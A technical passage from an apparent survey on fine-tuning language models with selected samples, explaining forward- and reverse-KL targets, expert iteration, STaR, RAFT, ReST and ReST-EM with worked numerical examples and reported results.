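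### What training teaches at each token

A language model learns next-token probabilities, so it helps to know what the filtered distribution requires of them. Let h be a prefix, meaning the text of an answer so far, and let S(h) be the probability that the base policy, continuing from h, ends with an accepted answer. Before the first token, S is Z. The base policy produces an accepted answer beginning with h with probability π_0(h) S(h), so under the filtered distribution an answer begins with h with probability

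q_f(h) = π_0(h) S(h) / Z

Dividing this expression for the prefix h plus a token a by the one for h alone gives the next-token probability:

q_f(a | h) = π_0(a | h) × S(ha) / S(h)

The filtered distribution thus multiplies each next-token probability by the ratio of the base policy's chance of success after the token to its chance before it. Suppose the base policy starts a problem with algebra 80% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, and starts with geometry 20% of the time and succeeds in 60%. Its chance of success before it starts is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The filtered distribution therefore starts with algebra with probability 0.8 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.4 and with geometry with probability 0.2 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.6. Over a complete accepted answer, the ratios multiply to 1/Z, which agrees with the formula for whole answers.

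To match this target, a model has to account, at every token, for the base policy's chance of succeeding from that point. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this chance a value function. Dymetman uses a checker that accepts a three-token text only if the first and last tokens are the same. If the base policy picks uniformly from three tokens, its chance of success stays at one third until the last token. The target therefore leaves the first two choices unchanged, then multiplies the last token's probability by 3 if it matches the first and by 0 if it does not. A model that looks only at the previous token cannot represent this, because the last choice depends on a token two places back. It can represent many other distributions that always pass the checker, but they are less useful.

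The forward KL also splits by token:

KL(q || π_θ) = Σ_h q(h) KL( q(· | h) || π_θ(· | h) )

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) uses the same split to measure which parts of an artificial language a trained model has learned. The next-token error after each prefix is weighted by how often the target's answers begin with that prefix. Small errors add up over long answers. An average of 0.0005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens totals 0.5 nats per answer, at which as few as 61% of the model's answers could be valid.

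The weights q(h) also determine which situations the model is trained on. Suppose the base policy makes a slip in its first line 30% of the time, recovers in 2% of those cases, and succeeds 70% of the time when it makes no slip. Z is then 0.496, and only 1.2% of the accepted answers contain the slip. A model that matched the target would also slip 1.2% of the time. If training only brings the rate down to 10%, though, the slip is about eight times as common in the model's answers as in its training data. A prefix from which the base policy never succeeds has a weight of zero, so the model gets no training there, and its behaviour after such a prefix changes only as a side effect of training elsewhere.

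Supervised fine-tuning trains on one sampled token at each position, which gives a noisy signal about the full distribution. On harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues tested a less noisy loss that compares the model's full next-token distribution with the base policy's. This suits prompts where the filter accepts almost everything, because S is then close to 1 at every position and the filtered distribution is nearly the base policy. On prompts with many rejections, the same loss would train the model to match the unfiltered base policy, and correcting it would require S after every possible token. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the change lowered their combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals from 29.65% to 26.4% and raised average reasoning accuracy from 43.97% to 45.5%.

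### A finite pool can be memorised

The identity concerns an average over q, but a developer has only a fixed pool of kept answers. Training on the pool minimises the forward KL to its empirical distribution, which is how often each answer appears in the pool. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that a model can overfit to such a pool.

An answer with a 2% share of q has a 52% chance of being missing from 32 kept samples (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). A developer would need 149 kept samples for a 95% chance of including it. If it is missing, the training loss does not penalise the model for losing it, even though the true forward KL would grow without limit as the answer's probability fell. The mass-covering behaviour of forward KL therefore preserves only answers that appear in the kept samples, although answers to other prompts that use the same method may still help to preserve a missing one.

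Memorisation can push the training loss far below the level the identity allows for a real fit. Lee and colleagues report that their filtered data has a perplexity of 1.55 under the original Qwen3-1.7B model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this is 0.44 nats per token, or about 220 nats for a 500-token answer. A model that had memorised four stored answers to a prompt, and repeated each a quarter of the time, would have a loss of only ln 4, or 1.4 nats, per answer. New accepted answers to the same prompt would reveal the memorisation, because the model would give them very low probabilities. Lee and colleagues stopped training after three passes over the data, which limits memorisation but also means that the resulting model is not the exact minimiser of the forward KL.

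### Easy prompts supply most of the data

Pooled data contain more answers to easy prompts, as the previous section noted, so training on them minimises a weighted average:

Σ_x Z(x) KL( q(· | x) || π_θ(· | x) ) / Σ_x Z(x)

The target for each prompt is still the filtered distribution, so the weights would not affect a model that could match every target at once. A real model has to compromise between targets, and the weights favour prompts it already answers well. Suppose we draw ten samples for each of two prompts, one with Z = 0.8 and one with Z = 0.05. The expected numbers of accepted answers are 8 and 0.5, so the easy prompt supplies 94% of the data in expectation. The hard prompt supplies no data 60% of the time.

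Keeping a fixed number of answers per prompt removes the imbalance, but at Z = 0.05 each kept answer takes 20 draws on average. A common compromise is to sample until one answer passes, with a limit of K attempts. *CoTranslator* (2026) shows that this limit doesn't change each prompt's target distribution, and that a prompt is kept with probability 1 − (1 − Z)^K. With K = 10, the easy prompt in the example is nearly always kept and the hard one is kept 40% of the time, so the easy prompt's share falls from 94% to 71%. With K = 50, its share falls to 52%, and the hard prompt takes 18.5 draws on average.

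Some filters shift the prompt weights the other way. One rule from earlier safety work samples five answers to a prompt, discards the prompt unless all five are safe, and keeps one answer at random. Lee and colleagues note that a prompt then survives with probability Z⁵, which is 59% at Z = 0.9 and 3% at Z = 0.5. The kept answer still follows the filtered distribution exactly, but nearly all the training is on prompts that the model already handles safely. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on this data raised its combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals from 19.6% to 21.3%. Lee and colleagues' method reached 4.5%, but it also changed how the model produced its answers, so the prompt weights may explain only part of the gap.

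### Removing duplicates changes the target

After a developer deletes repeated answers, supervised training still minimises a forward KL, but the target is the flatter distribution described in the previous section. The difference is slight in the five-answer example, where a model that perfectly matched the deduplicated target for batches of ten would be 0.015 nats from the filtered distribution.

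Deduplication matters more when one short answer dominates. Suppose the base policy gives one accepted answer 90% of the time and a second accepted answer 10% of the time, and the developer samples a large batch. After deduplication, the pool contains each answer once, so the model is trained towards an even split. The forward KL from the filtered distribution to that split is 0.37 nats. The developer may want the extra variety, but the trained model is no longer as close as possible to the base policy. Deduplication also changes the prompt weights, since eight identical correct answers to an easy question become one training example.

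### Samples from another source

The training target is the distribution the samples came from, filtered by selection. If the samples did not come from the base policy, the target differs from the base policy's filtered distribution, even with the same checker and prompts.

Sampling settings alone can cause a mismatch. Many developers sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes those probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31. The kept answers then come from a narrower distribution than the one that training adjusts, and a perfect fit would reproduce that narrowness.

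Lee and colleagues deliberately change the source of the samples. Their models seldom refuse some harmful requests, so filtering ordinary samples would leave very few examples. They therefore add an instruction telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They then sample answers, filter them, and train the model to give the accepted answers without the instruction. The instruction raises the acceptance rate but can also change the relative frequencies of the accepted answers.

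Let w(y) be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of an accepted answer y, and let v be the variance of w under the original filtered distribution, divided by the square of the mean of w. The KL divergence of the new target from the original is at most ln(1 + v). If the instruction makes every acceptable refusal 20 times as likely, v is zero and the target stays the same. If there are two equally likely acceptable refusals and the instruction makes one 30 times as likely and the other 10 times as likely, the acceptance rate still rises 20-fold, but the target's probability is now split 75 to 25 between them. The divergence is then 0.13 nats, within the bound of 0.22.

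Samples from a different model can put the target much further from the original model. Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points when Lee and colleagues trained it on safety data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size from another developer. STAR-1, a safety dataset written by a larger model, also had a perplexity of 7.35 under the original Qwen3-1.7B, against 1.55 for Qwen3-1.7B's own steered answers. But the datasets also differ in the quality and style of their reasoning, and Lee and colleagues caution that divergence from the target does not by itself determine how a fine-tuned model performs.

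### The same gradient with fresh samples

Supervised fine-tuning usually relies on a pool collected in advance, which makes it easy to assume that forward KL requires one. It doesn't. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use the fact that the gradient of the forward KL can come from any distribution p that covers the target, provided each sample has the right weight:

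∇ KL(q || π_θ) = − E_{y∼p} [ (q(y)/p(y)) ∇ ln π_θ(y) ]

Here E stands for an average over answers drawn from p. The factor q(y)/p(y) is an importance weight, which corrects for p producing some answers more often than the target does and others less often. For the filtered distribution, the choice of p gives three versions of the same gradient:

| Source of the samples | Weight on an accepted answer | Weight on a rejected answer |
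|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 1 | (never occurs) |
| Base policy | 1/Z | 0 |
| Current model | π_0(y) / (Z π_θ(y)) | 0 |

Sampling from the filtered distribution or the base policy amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Sampling from the current model gives KL-DPG, where DPG stands for distributional policy gradient. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) gave it that name in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, as the forward-KL case of a method that works for any f-divergence, and traced the original algorithm to Parshakova and colleagues (2019). Khalifa and colleagues had used an intermediate version, in which they sampled from a stored copy of the model. The copy was at first the base policy, and they replaced it with the current model only when the current model had a lower estimated forward KL to the target.

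Kruszewski and colleagues derive rejection-sampling fine-tuning from KL-DPG by replacing the current model's samples with samples from the base policy. They add that KL-DPG wastes fewer samples, because the current model's acceptance rate rises during training, and that it never runs out of new samples to train on.

The weights also let KL-DPG correct a model that has drifted. They average 1 over the current model's answers, so subtracting 1 from each leaves the gradient unchanged on average and reduces its noise. Suppose the model in the five-answer example has drifted to a probability of 0.72 for y3 and 0.05 for y1, where the target has 0.36 and 0.20. After the subtraction, the weight on y3 is 0.36/0.72 − 1 = −0.5, so the update lowers its probability even though y3 is a correct answer. The weight on y1 is 0.20/0.05 − 1 = 3, and the weight on every wrong answer is −1. At the first step,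 when the current model is the base policy, all accepted answers have equal weight, and the update matches that of plain reward-maximising reinforcement learning up to scale.

These versions are equal for exact averages, but they can differ in practical implementations. KL-DPG needs Z for every problem, and in experiments on Lean proofs, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from the same four answers they used for each update. If only one of the four is accepted, its ratio π_0/π_θ appears in both the weight and the estimate of Z and cancels, so the weight is 4 whether the model produces that answer too often or almost never. Estimating Z beforehand from 128 base-policy samples gave no clear improvement in their test.

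They also capped the weights at 10, after subtracting 1, because training was unstable without a cap. The cap weakens the correction for answers that the model has nearly stopped producing. An answer that makes up 2% of the target distribution and 0.01% of the model's should have a weight of 199 rather than 10. With four samples per visit, it would appear only about once in 2,500 visits to the problem, and their training run visited each problem about three times. A fixed pool that contained the answer would include it on every pass.

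## Repeating the cycle in RAFT, ReST and expert iteration

Developers often run several rounds of selection and supervised training. If the model fits the selected samples perfectly, some selection rules have no further effect after the first round, while others push the model towards a single answer. In practice the fit is imperfect, which explains much of what the published experiments found.

### Expert iteration and STaR

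*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite edges of a board. In each round, a fast neural network (the apprentice) plays against itself to generate positions. A slow tree search (the expert) simulates thousands of continuations from each position to find a strong move. A new network trains on the expert's moves and then guides the next search, so the expert improves too.

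Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the single move that the search chose, and another to predict the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. If 5,200 of 10,000 simulations went to one move and 4,800 to another, the second network's targets were 52% and 48%. Training on these shares is a forward-KL fit to the search's distribution. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other.

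According to Anthony and colleagues, progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the current network, and on how closely the next network matches the expert. When developers apply the loop to language models, selecting samples by reward replaces the tree search.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the cycle with models that explain their reasoning before answering. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write one explanation for each training problem. They kept the explanations that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the resulting model to write the next set.

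STaR uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. It therefore trains on a single explanation for each problem rather than on the filtered distribution. A problem that the model would solve in 40% of random samples contributes nothing if its greedy answer is wrong. Improvement stops when the model solves no new training problems.

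To learn from the problems the model got wrong as well, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, had the model write an explanation leading to it, and trained on the explanation without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions with five options, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. Their method, STaR, reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints, and hints added 0.6 points.

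Checking only the final answer accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. If a model reasons soundly on 20% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 36% right, and 44% of its accepted explanations are unsound. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures let through more unsound explanations and produced worse models.

### RAFT, ReST and ReST-EM step by step

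RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), repeats best-of-n distillation. In each round, the developer draws a batch of prompts, samples n answers to each from the current model, and scores the answers with a reward model. The developer then trains the current model on the best answer to each prompt, and repeats the loop until the average reward stops rising. In an optional variant, the developer subtracts β ln(π_θ(y)/π_0(y)) from each score before ranking, which favours answers that the base policy π_0 is also likely to give.

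ReST (reinforced self-training) separates sampling from training so that it can reuse each batch of samples for several rounds of training. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied it to machine translation, starting from a model trained on human translations. In the Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, and a reward model scores them along with the human ones. In the first Improve step, the model trains on every translation whose score exceeds a threshold. Further Improve steps raise the threshold and train on a smaller, higher-scoring subset of the same pool, with a lower learning rate to limit overfitting. The final model then generates the pool in the next Grow step.

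ReST-EM is a simpler version of ReST for tasks with a yes/no checker. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem, and kept the correct ones, up to ten per problem. They fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and used the fine-tuned model to generate samples for the next round. ReST-EM has only one Improve step per round because a yes/no score allows only one useful threshold, so repeated steps would all use the same data.

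| Method | Source of better answers | Model trained in each round | Other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Tree search guided by the network | A new network | None in the basic version |
| STaR | Correct greedy answers | The original model | Explanations written with a hint |
| RAFT | Best of n samples | The latest model | None |
| ReST | Samples above a rising threshold | The latest model | Human translations |
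| ReST-EM | Correct samples, at most ten per problem | The original model | None |

The limit of ten only partly corrects the dominance of easy problems. If the model generates 32 samples for each of two problems, and solves one 90% of the time and the other 5% of the time, the easier problem supplies 95% of the data without the limit and 86% with it.

### The expectation-maximisation account

Singh and colleagues derive their method from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to maximise a likelihood that depends on unobserved variables. Let A(y), between 0 and 1, be the score of an answer y. The quantity to maximise is the logarithm of the model's expected score:

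ln Z(θ) = ln Σ_y π_θ(y) A(y)

Take any distribution q that puts all its probability on answers with a score above zero, and let q_θ(y) = π_θ(y) A(y) / Z(θ) be the model's own output reweighted by score. Then

ln Z(θ) = E_q[ ln A(y) ] − KL(q || π_θ) + KL(q || q_θ)

Writing out the logarithms confirms this, because everything on the right cancels except ln Z(θ). The last term is never negative, so the first two terms together are a lower bound on ln Z(θ).

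EM raises this bound in two alternating steps:

1. The E-step keeps the model fixed and chooses the q that makes the bound highest. The best choice is q_θ, which makes the last term zero, so that the bound equals ln Z(θ). For a yes/no checker, q_θ is the current model's filtered distribution.
2. The M-step keeps q fixed and adjusts θ. Since E_q[ln A(y)] does not depend on θ, the highest bound comes from minimising KL(q || π_θ), the forward-KL fit of supervised fine-tuning.

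Combining the steps gives a guarantee. If q is the reweighted output of the old model, then

ln Z(θ_new) ≥ ln Z(θ_old) + KL(q || π_old) − KL(q || π_new)

Reducing the forward KL through training therefore raises the log of the expected score by at least as much. For a yes/no checker, this gives the previous section's bound that validity is at least exp(−KL). The guarantee holds even if the fit is imperfect or the model family doesn't contain the target. But it applies to the true distribution q on the training prompts, so it doesn't protect against overfitting a finite pool of samples or failing on new prompts.

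The guarantee depends on how the developer weights prompts. Training on all accepted answers pooled together, as in the formula Singh and colleagues give, guarantees that average validity across training prompts does not fall. Training on the same number of answers for every prompt instead guarantees that the average of ln Z, the logarithm of a prompt's validity, does not fall, which gives hard prompts more influence. Suppose two prompts have validities of 0.80 and 0.05. Raising either by five percentage points increases average validity equally, but it adds only 0.06 to the sum of the logarithms for the first prompt and 0.69 for the second, whose validity doubles. ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per prompt gives a weighting between these two.

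The base policy determines where the loop starts, but the EM objective has no penalty for later models moving away from it.

### What exact repetition does

If the model matches its target exactly in every round, each round multiplies the current policy by A(y) and renormalises. After k rounds, the policy is therefore proportional to π_0(y) A(y)^k, where π_0 is the base policy.

For a yes/no filter, A(y) is 0 or 1, so A(y)^k equals A(y). After one round the model gives only acceptable answers, so in the second round the checker accepts every sample and the target distribution is the model's own. The five-answer example reaches (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) after one round and stays there.

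A rule that accepts some answers only part of the time changes the model further with each round. For the exponential tilt, k rounds at temperature β give the same distribution as one round at β/k. In the example, tilting by validity with β = 0.5 raises the share of valid answers to 88% after one round, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. With a graded reward, repeated rounds concentrate the model's output on the highest-scoring answers.

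Best-of-n selection compounds faster. If one draw from the base policy scores no higher than y with probability F(y), the best of n draws does so with probability F(y)^n. If the fine-tuned model matches this distribution exactly, the best of n draws from it scores no higher than y with probability (F(y)^n)^n, or F(y)^(n²). After k such rounds, the model matches best-of-n^k sampling from the original base policy.

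Three rounds of best-of-8 give the same target distribution as one round of best-of-512, with 24 samples per prompt instead of 512. Sessa and colleagues' iterative version of BOND compounds in the same way by updating its reference model during training. Dong and colleagues give a related reason for repeating the loop. If rewards lie in a range of width B, best-of-n can raise the average reward by at most B√(ln n / 2), so extra samples in a single round bring diminishing returns.

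Repeating the cycle makes the model's answers less varied. In the five-answer example, repeated best-of-4 raises the probability of the top-ranked answer, y3, from 18% to 55% after one round, 96% after two and over 99.999% after three. For long answers that rarely repeat, each round after the first adds roughly ln n nats of KL divergence from the base policy, or about 2.1 nats when n is 8. RAFT's ideal end point is a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, which is also the solution Dong and colleagues give for their objective.

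ReST's rising thresholds do not compound in this way. Every translation that passes the highest threshold also passes the lower ones, so with exact fitting only the last Improve step affects the target. The earlier steps help because the model does not fit exactly, and because they let it train on a larger pool before the small one. The human translations in the pool do change the target in later rounds. With exact fitting and fixed thresholds, repeated Grow steps would slowly move the model towards the filtered human translations. On one dataset, ReST drew 100 samples for every human reference, so the human share was about 1% before filtering, and the effect over one or two Grow steps was probably small.

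The effect of sampling at a temperature below 1 also compounds over rounds, even if the filter accepts every sample. ReST samples at 0.8 and ReST-EM at 0.7. If the model fits its samples exactly, it learns the sharpened probabilities, and the next round sharpens them again. At 0.7, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 77% and 23% after three rounds, and after many rounds the model almost always picks the likelier token.

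If a model exactly fits the distribution left by a fixed filter, applying the filter again changes nothing. Later rounds can still help when the fit is imperfect, because a model that still gives wrong answers benefits from another round. They can also help through generalisation across prompts. Suppose the base policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts. The chance of at least one correct solution in 32 samples is 28%, and tripling the number of samples raises it to 62%. But if training on other problems raises the success rate to 5%, 32 new samples have an 81% chance of including a correct solution. Later rounds can therefore produce training data for problems that had none in the first.

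If each round fits its target distribution exactly, starting from the original model or the latest one gives the same result, because the starting point doesn't change which model minimises the forward KL. In practice training stops early, so restarting from the original model keeps more of its behaviour on tasks outside the training set.

### What finite samples lose

A fixed filter keeps the proportions of different correct answers unchanged only on average. Suppose that in each round the developer keeps ten accepted answers to a prompt, and the model learns to reproduce their proportions exactly. An answer with a 20% share might appear three times among the ten, which raises its share to 30%. The next round then starts from 30%. If the answer is ever missing from the ten, its share drops to zero and it can't return.

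Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. An answer's expected share stays the same from round to round, but variety falls. Variety, measured as the probability that two random answers from the model differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/m each round. In the filtered five-answer example it starts at 0.64. With ten kept answers per round, it falls on average to 0.46 after three rounds and 0.22 after ten. Eventually only one answer remains. Each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so y1 survives 20% of the time even though the checker scores all correct answers equally.

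The loss depends on the number of rounds and the size of each pool. On average, three rounds retain 73% of the original variety if each round keeps ten answers, and 97% if each keeps 100. Anthony and colleagues' online version of expert iteration trains on the data from all previous rounds together. They adopted it to save computation, but it would also slow the loss. Under the same assumptions, it retains about 84% of the original variety with ten new answers per round, however many rounds there are, because the early data stay in the pool and later random variations have a smaller effect.

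Real models should lose less than this calculation suggests, because they don't reproduce a pool exactly, they give every answer a positive probability, and answers to other prompts can keep a method in use. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so the calculation applies to methods or styles of answer rather than to exact texts. Restarting from the original model helps only if training leaves part of the original distribution in place, because the new pool still comes from the previous round's model.

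### Results on LLaMA-7B, translation and problem-solving

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies and trained a separate reward model on the comparisons. Each RAFT round used 2,048 prompts and two passes over the selected replies. They compared RAFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 4,608 held-out samples.

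| Model | Best-of-n reward at the start | Final reward | Perplexity | Distinct words per 100 | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.77 | 3.78 | 59.7 | 25.0% |
| PPO | – | 2.08 | 4.16 | 59.7 | 26.2% |
| RAFT, n = 8, temperature 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 3.92 | 58.1 | 23.0% |
| RAFT, n = 8, temperature 1 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 60.5 | 26.3% |
| RAFT, n = 32, temperature 1 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 61.1 | 25.8% |

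The first column of figures is the average reward from taking the best of n answers from the starting model. If one round had fitted its target exactly, a single answer from the new model would have had the same average reward. With n = 32, RAFT averaged only 2.29 after 10 to 12 rounds, against 3.43 for the first round's target, so it fell far short of the compounding that exact fitting would produce. Part of the gap comes from brief training. Another part comes from the prompts, because 12 rounds of 2,048 cover at most 30% of the 82,147 training prompts, and the test used new ones.

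Dong and colleagues report that RAFT at temperature 1 kept or improved diversity relative to the starting model. The last two columns support this for vocabulary, and the run at 0.7 shows the narrowing expected at lower temperatures. But these measures pool answers to thousands of prompts. A model that always gave the same reply to a given prompt could still use a wide vocabulary across the test set, so the figures are weak evidence of how many different answers the model gives to one prompt.

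In a blind comparison on 100 test prompts, human raters preferred RAFT with n = 32 to one PPO model in 66 cases, preferred PPO in 14 and declared 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT in 44 cases and PPO in 32, with 24 ties. Memory limits led Dong and colleagues to train PPO with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, while RAFT adjusted the full model, so the two methods also differed in which parameters they trained.

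Gulcehre and colleagues measured the effect of repetition more directly, on German-to-English translation. They sampled 100 translations of each source sentence, 16 million in total, and trained a small translation model with a reward scaled from 0 to 100. The supervised baseline scored 70.9. Training on all the samples without filtering raised the score to 71.9, and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change.

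If the model had exactly fit the data from the last of the four Improve steps, it would have scored above 95 on prompts with accepted samples, because the final threshold was at least that high. It actually scored 77.8, which left a large gap for the second Grow step to narrow. Its outputs also kept some variety, since taking the best of several samples still helped after training. The best ReST model needed fewer than ten samples to match the supervised baseline with 200.

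Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised baseline, but they ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. They ranked one Grow step highest, even though a second step raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to the reward model becoming less reliable as the trained model moves away from the reward model's training data.

Singh and colleagues applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 2,342 from the introductory part of APPS, a set of programming problems. The method raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.94 percentage points for the small model and 6.34 for the large one, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4 points respectively.

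Most of the gain came from the first round. On MATH, the large model's accuracy was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round reduced test accuracy. Training accuracy kept rising linearly on both datasets, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of problems, which would also explain why the results were worse on APPS, the smaller dataset. The EM guarantee applies to the training problems, so a fall in test accuracy does not contradict it.

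To test whether repeating the cycle helps more than just adding data, Singh and colleagues ran a single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem. Accuracy was 40.3%, below the second and third rounds of the repeated version. This is consistent with the idea that a better model solves problems the original model would miss even with more samples. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference is small and they did not repeat their training runs to measure random variation. In a related test, accuracy also fell slightly when they doubled the number of problems from 2,000 to 4,000.

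Restarting each round from the original model gave similar accuracy on APPS to continuing from the previous round's model, but did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. The models trained with restarts also showed no major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. These results suggest that restarting preserves general ability, though none of these tests measures how many distinct solutions the model gives.

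Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. The trained large model scored higher than its base policy at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, and the gap was usually largest at k = 1. Training therefore did not reduce the model's overall coverage of MATH problems. But pass@k needs only one correct solution, so it would not show whether the model had lost a second method for a problem it can still solve. Accuracy under majority voting, which picks the most common answer among 64 solutions, also rose, from 44.02% to 48.82%.

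### Selected samples alongside reinforcement learning

Reasoning models combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on the Chinese company's reasoning model, describes four training stages: supervised training on a small set of example solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, rejection sampling with supervised fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning. The third stage mixes reasoning and non-reasoning data to give a model trained mainly on mathematics and code more general skills, such as writing.

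*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the third stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek sampled from the reinforcement-learning model and kept only if correct. It also used about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, taken from the earlier model DeepSeek-V3 or from that model's training data. Lambert gives the same total of about 800,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the fine-tuning started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before any post-training, as in STaR and ReST-EM. If so, the reasoning examples came from the reinforcement-learning model rather than from the model being fine-tuned. Training on them would pass on whatever variety reinforcement learning had kept or lost, and the filter could not restore an approach that the reinforcement-learning model no longer used.

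*ReST-RL* (2025) combines selection with reinforcement learning. It samples solutions, filters them by reward, and cuts the accepted ones into prefixes. It then samples new continuations from each prefix and trains the model on them with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Each round starts from the previous round's model. The accepted solutions provide only the starting points, so the model can finish them differently and is not trained to reproduce their original endings.

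## On-policy reinforcement learning as reverse-KL matching

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and training on selected samples both fit a model to a reweighted version of the base policy, but they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions.

### The reverse-KL identity

Write the reward-tilted distribution as q_β(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_β, where Z_β makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its logarithm is ln π_0(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z_β. Substituting this into the definition of KL(π || q_β) for any policy π gives

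KL(π || q_β) = KL(π || π_0) − E_π[r]/β + ln Z_β

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the identity:

E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_0) = β [ ln Z_β − KL(π || q_β) ]

The left side is the penalised reward that reinforcement learning maximises. Z_β does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest penalised reward also has the lowest reverse KL to q_β. Dymetman notes that this holds within any set of policies, including the limited set that a real network can represent.

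In the five-answer example, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and a β of 0.5, ln Z_β is 1.43, so no policy can score above 0.72.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Penalised reward | Reverse KL to q_β (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Reward-tilted, q_β | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Filtered | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Always y3 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

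Always giving y3 is perfectly valid but scores worse than leaving the base policy alone, because the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite the objective with the penalty included in the reward, which becomes r(y) + β(ln π_0(y) − ln π_θ(y)). This reward falls for an answer as the model gives that answer more often. At the optimum it is the same for every answer, 0.72 in the example, so shifting probability from one answer to another doesn't increase the objective.

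Korbak and colleagues interpret the base policy as a Bayesian prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and q_β as the posterior. This interpretation treats choosing the target and approximating it as separate problems. Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the posterior, while reinforcement learning is a form of variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

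Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL-penalised method works because it matches a target, rather than because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty degrades a model's text, while forward-KL methods that are not reinforcement learning work about as well as the penalised kind. The argument is reasonable, but the penalty may also help for the simpler reason that it keeps the model close to the kinds of answers its reward model can score reliably. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL from the base policy.

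### Why reinforcement learning needs a softened target

The methods are not symmetric when the target is the filtered distribution q_f. A language model gives every wrong answer some probability, so its reverse KL to q_f is always infinite, while the forward KL stays finite. The reverse KL is infinite whether the model is wrong half the time or once in a billion attempts, so it can't be used to train the model to make fewer errors.

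Lowering β brings q_β closer to the filtered distribution q_f, but Dymetman proves that KL(q_β || q_f) is infinite at every positive β. Reinforcement learning can therefore approach the filtered distribution only through the softened targets q_β. Kruszewski and colleagues instead use α-divergences, which range between the two directions of KL and some of which stay finite.

The cost of softening becomes clear when the reverse KL is split into parts. If V is the model's validity and Z is the base policy's, then for small β,

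KL(π || q_β) ≈ KL(π || π_0) + ln Z + (1 − V)/β

The last term is the error rate divided by β. An error rate of 1% adds 0.1 nats when β is 0.1, one nat when β is 0.01, and ten nats when β is 0.001. For a fully valid policy, the other two terms sum to its KL divergence from the filtered distribution, which is 1.61 nats for a policy that always gives y1.

When β is below about 0.006, always giving y1 therefore scores better on the objective than keeping all three correct answers in their original proportions with a 1% error rate. The filtered distribution scores better than either, so only a model that cannot remove its last errors without losing variety faces this trade-off.

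### Without the penalty, variety has no value

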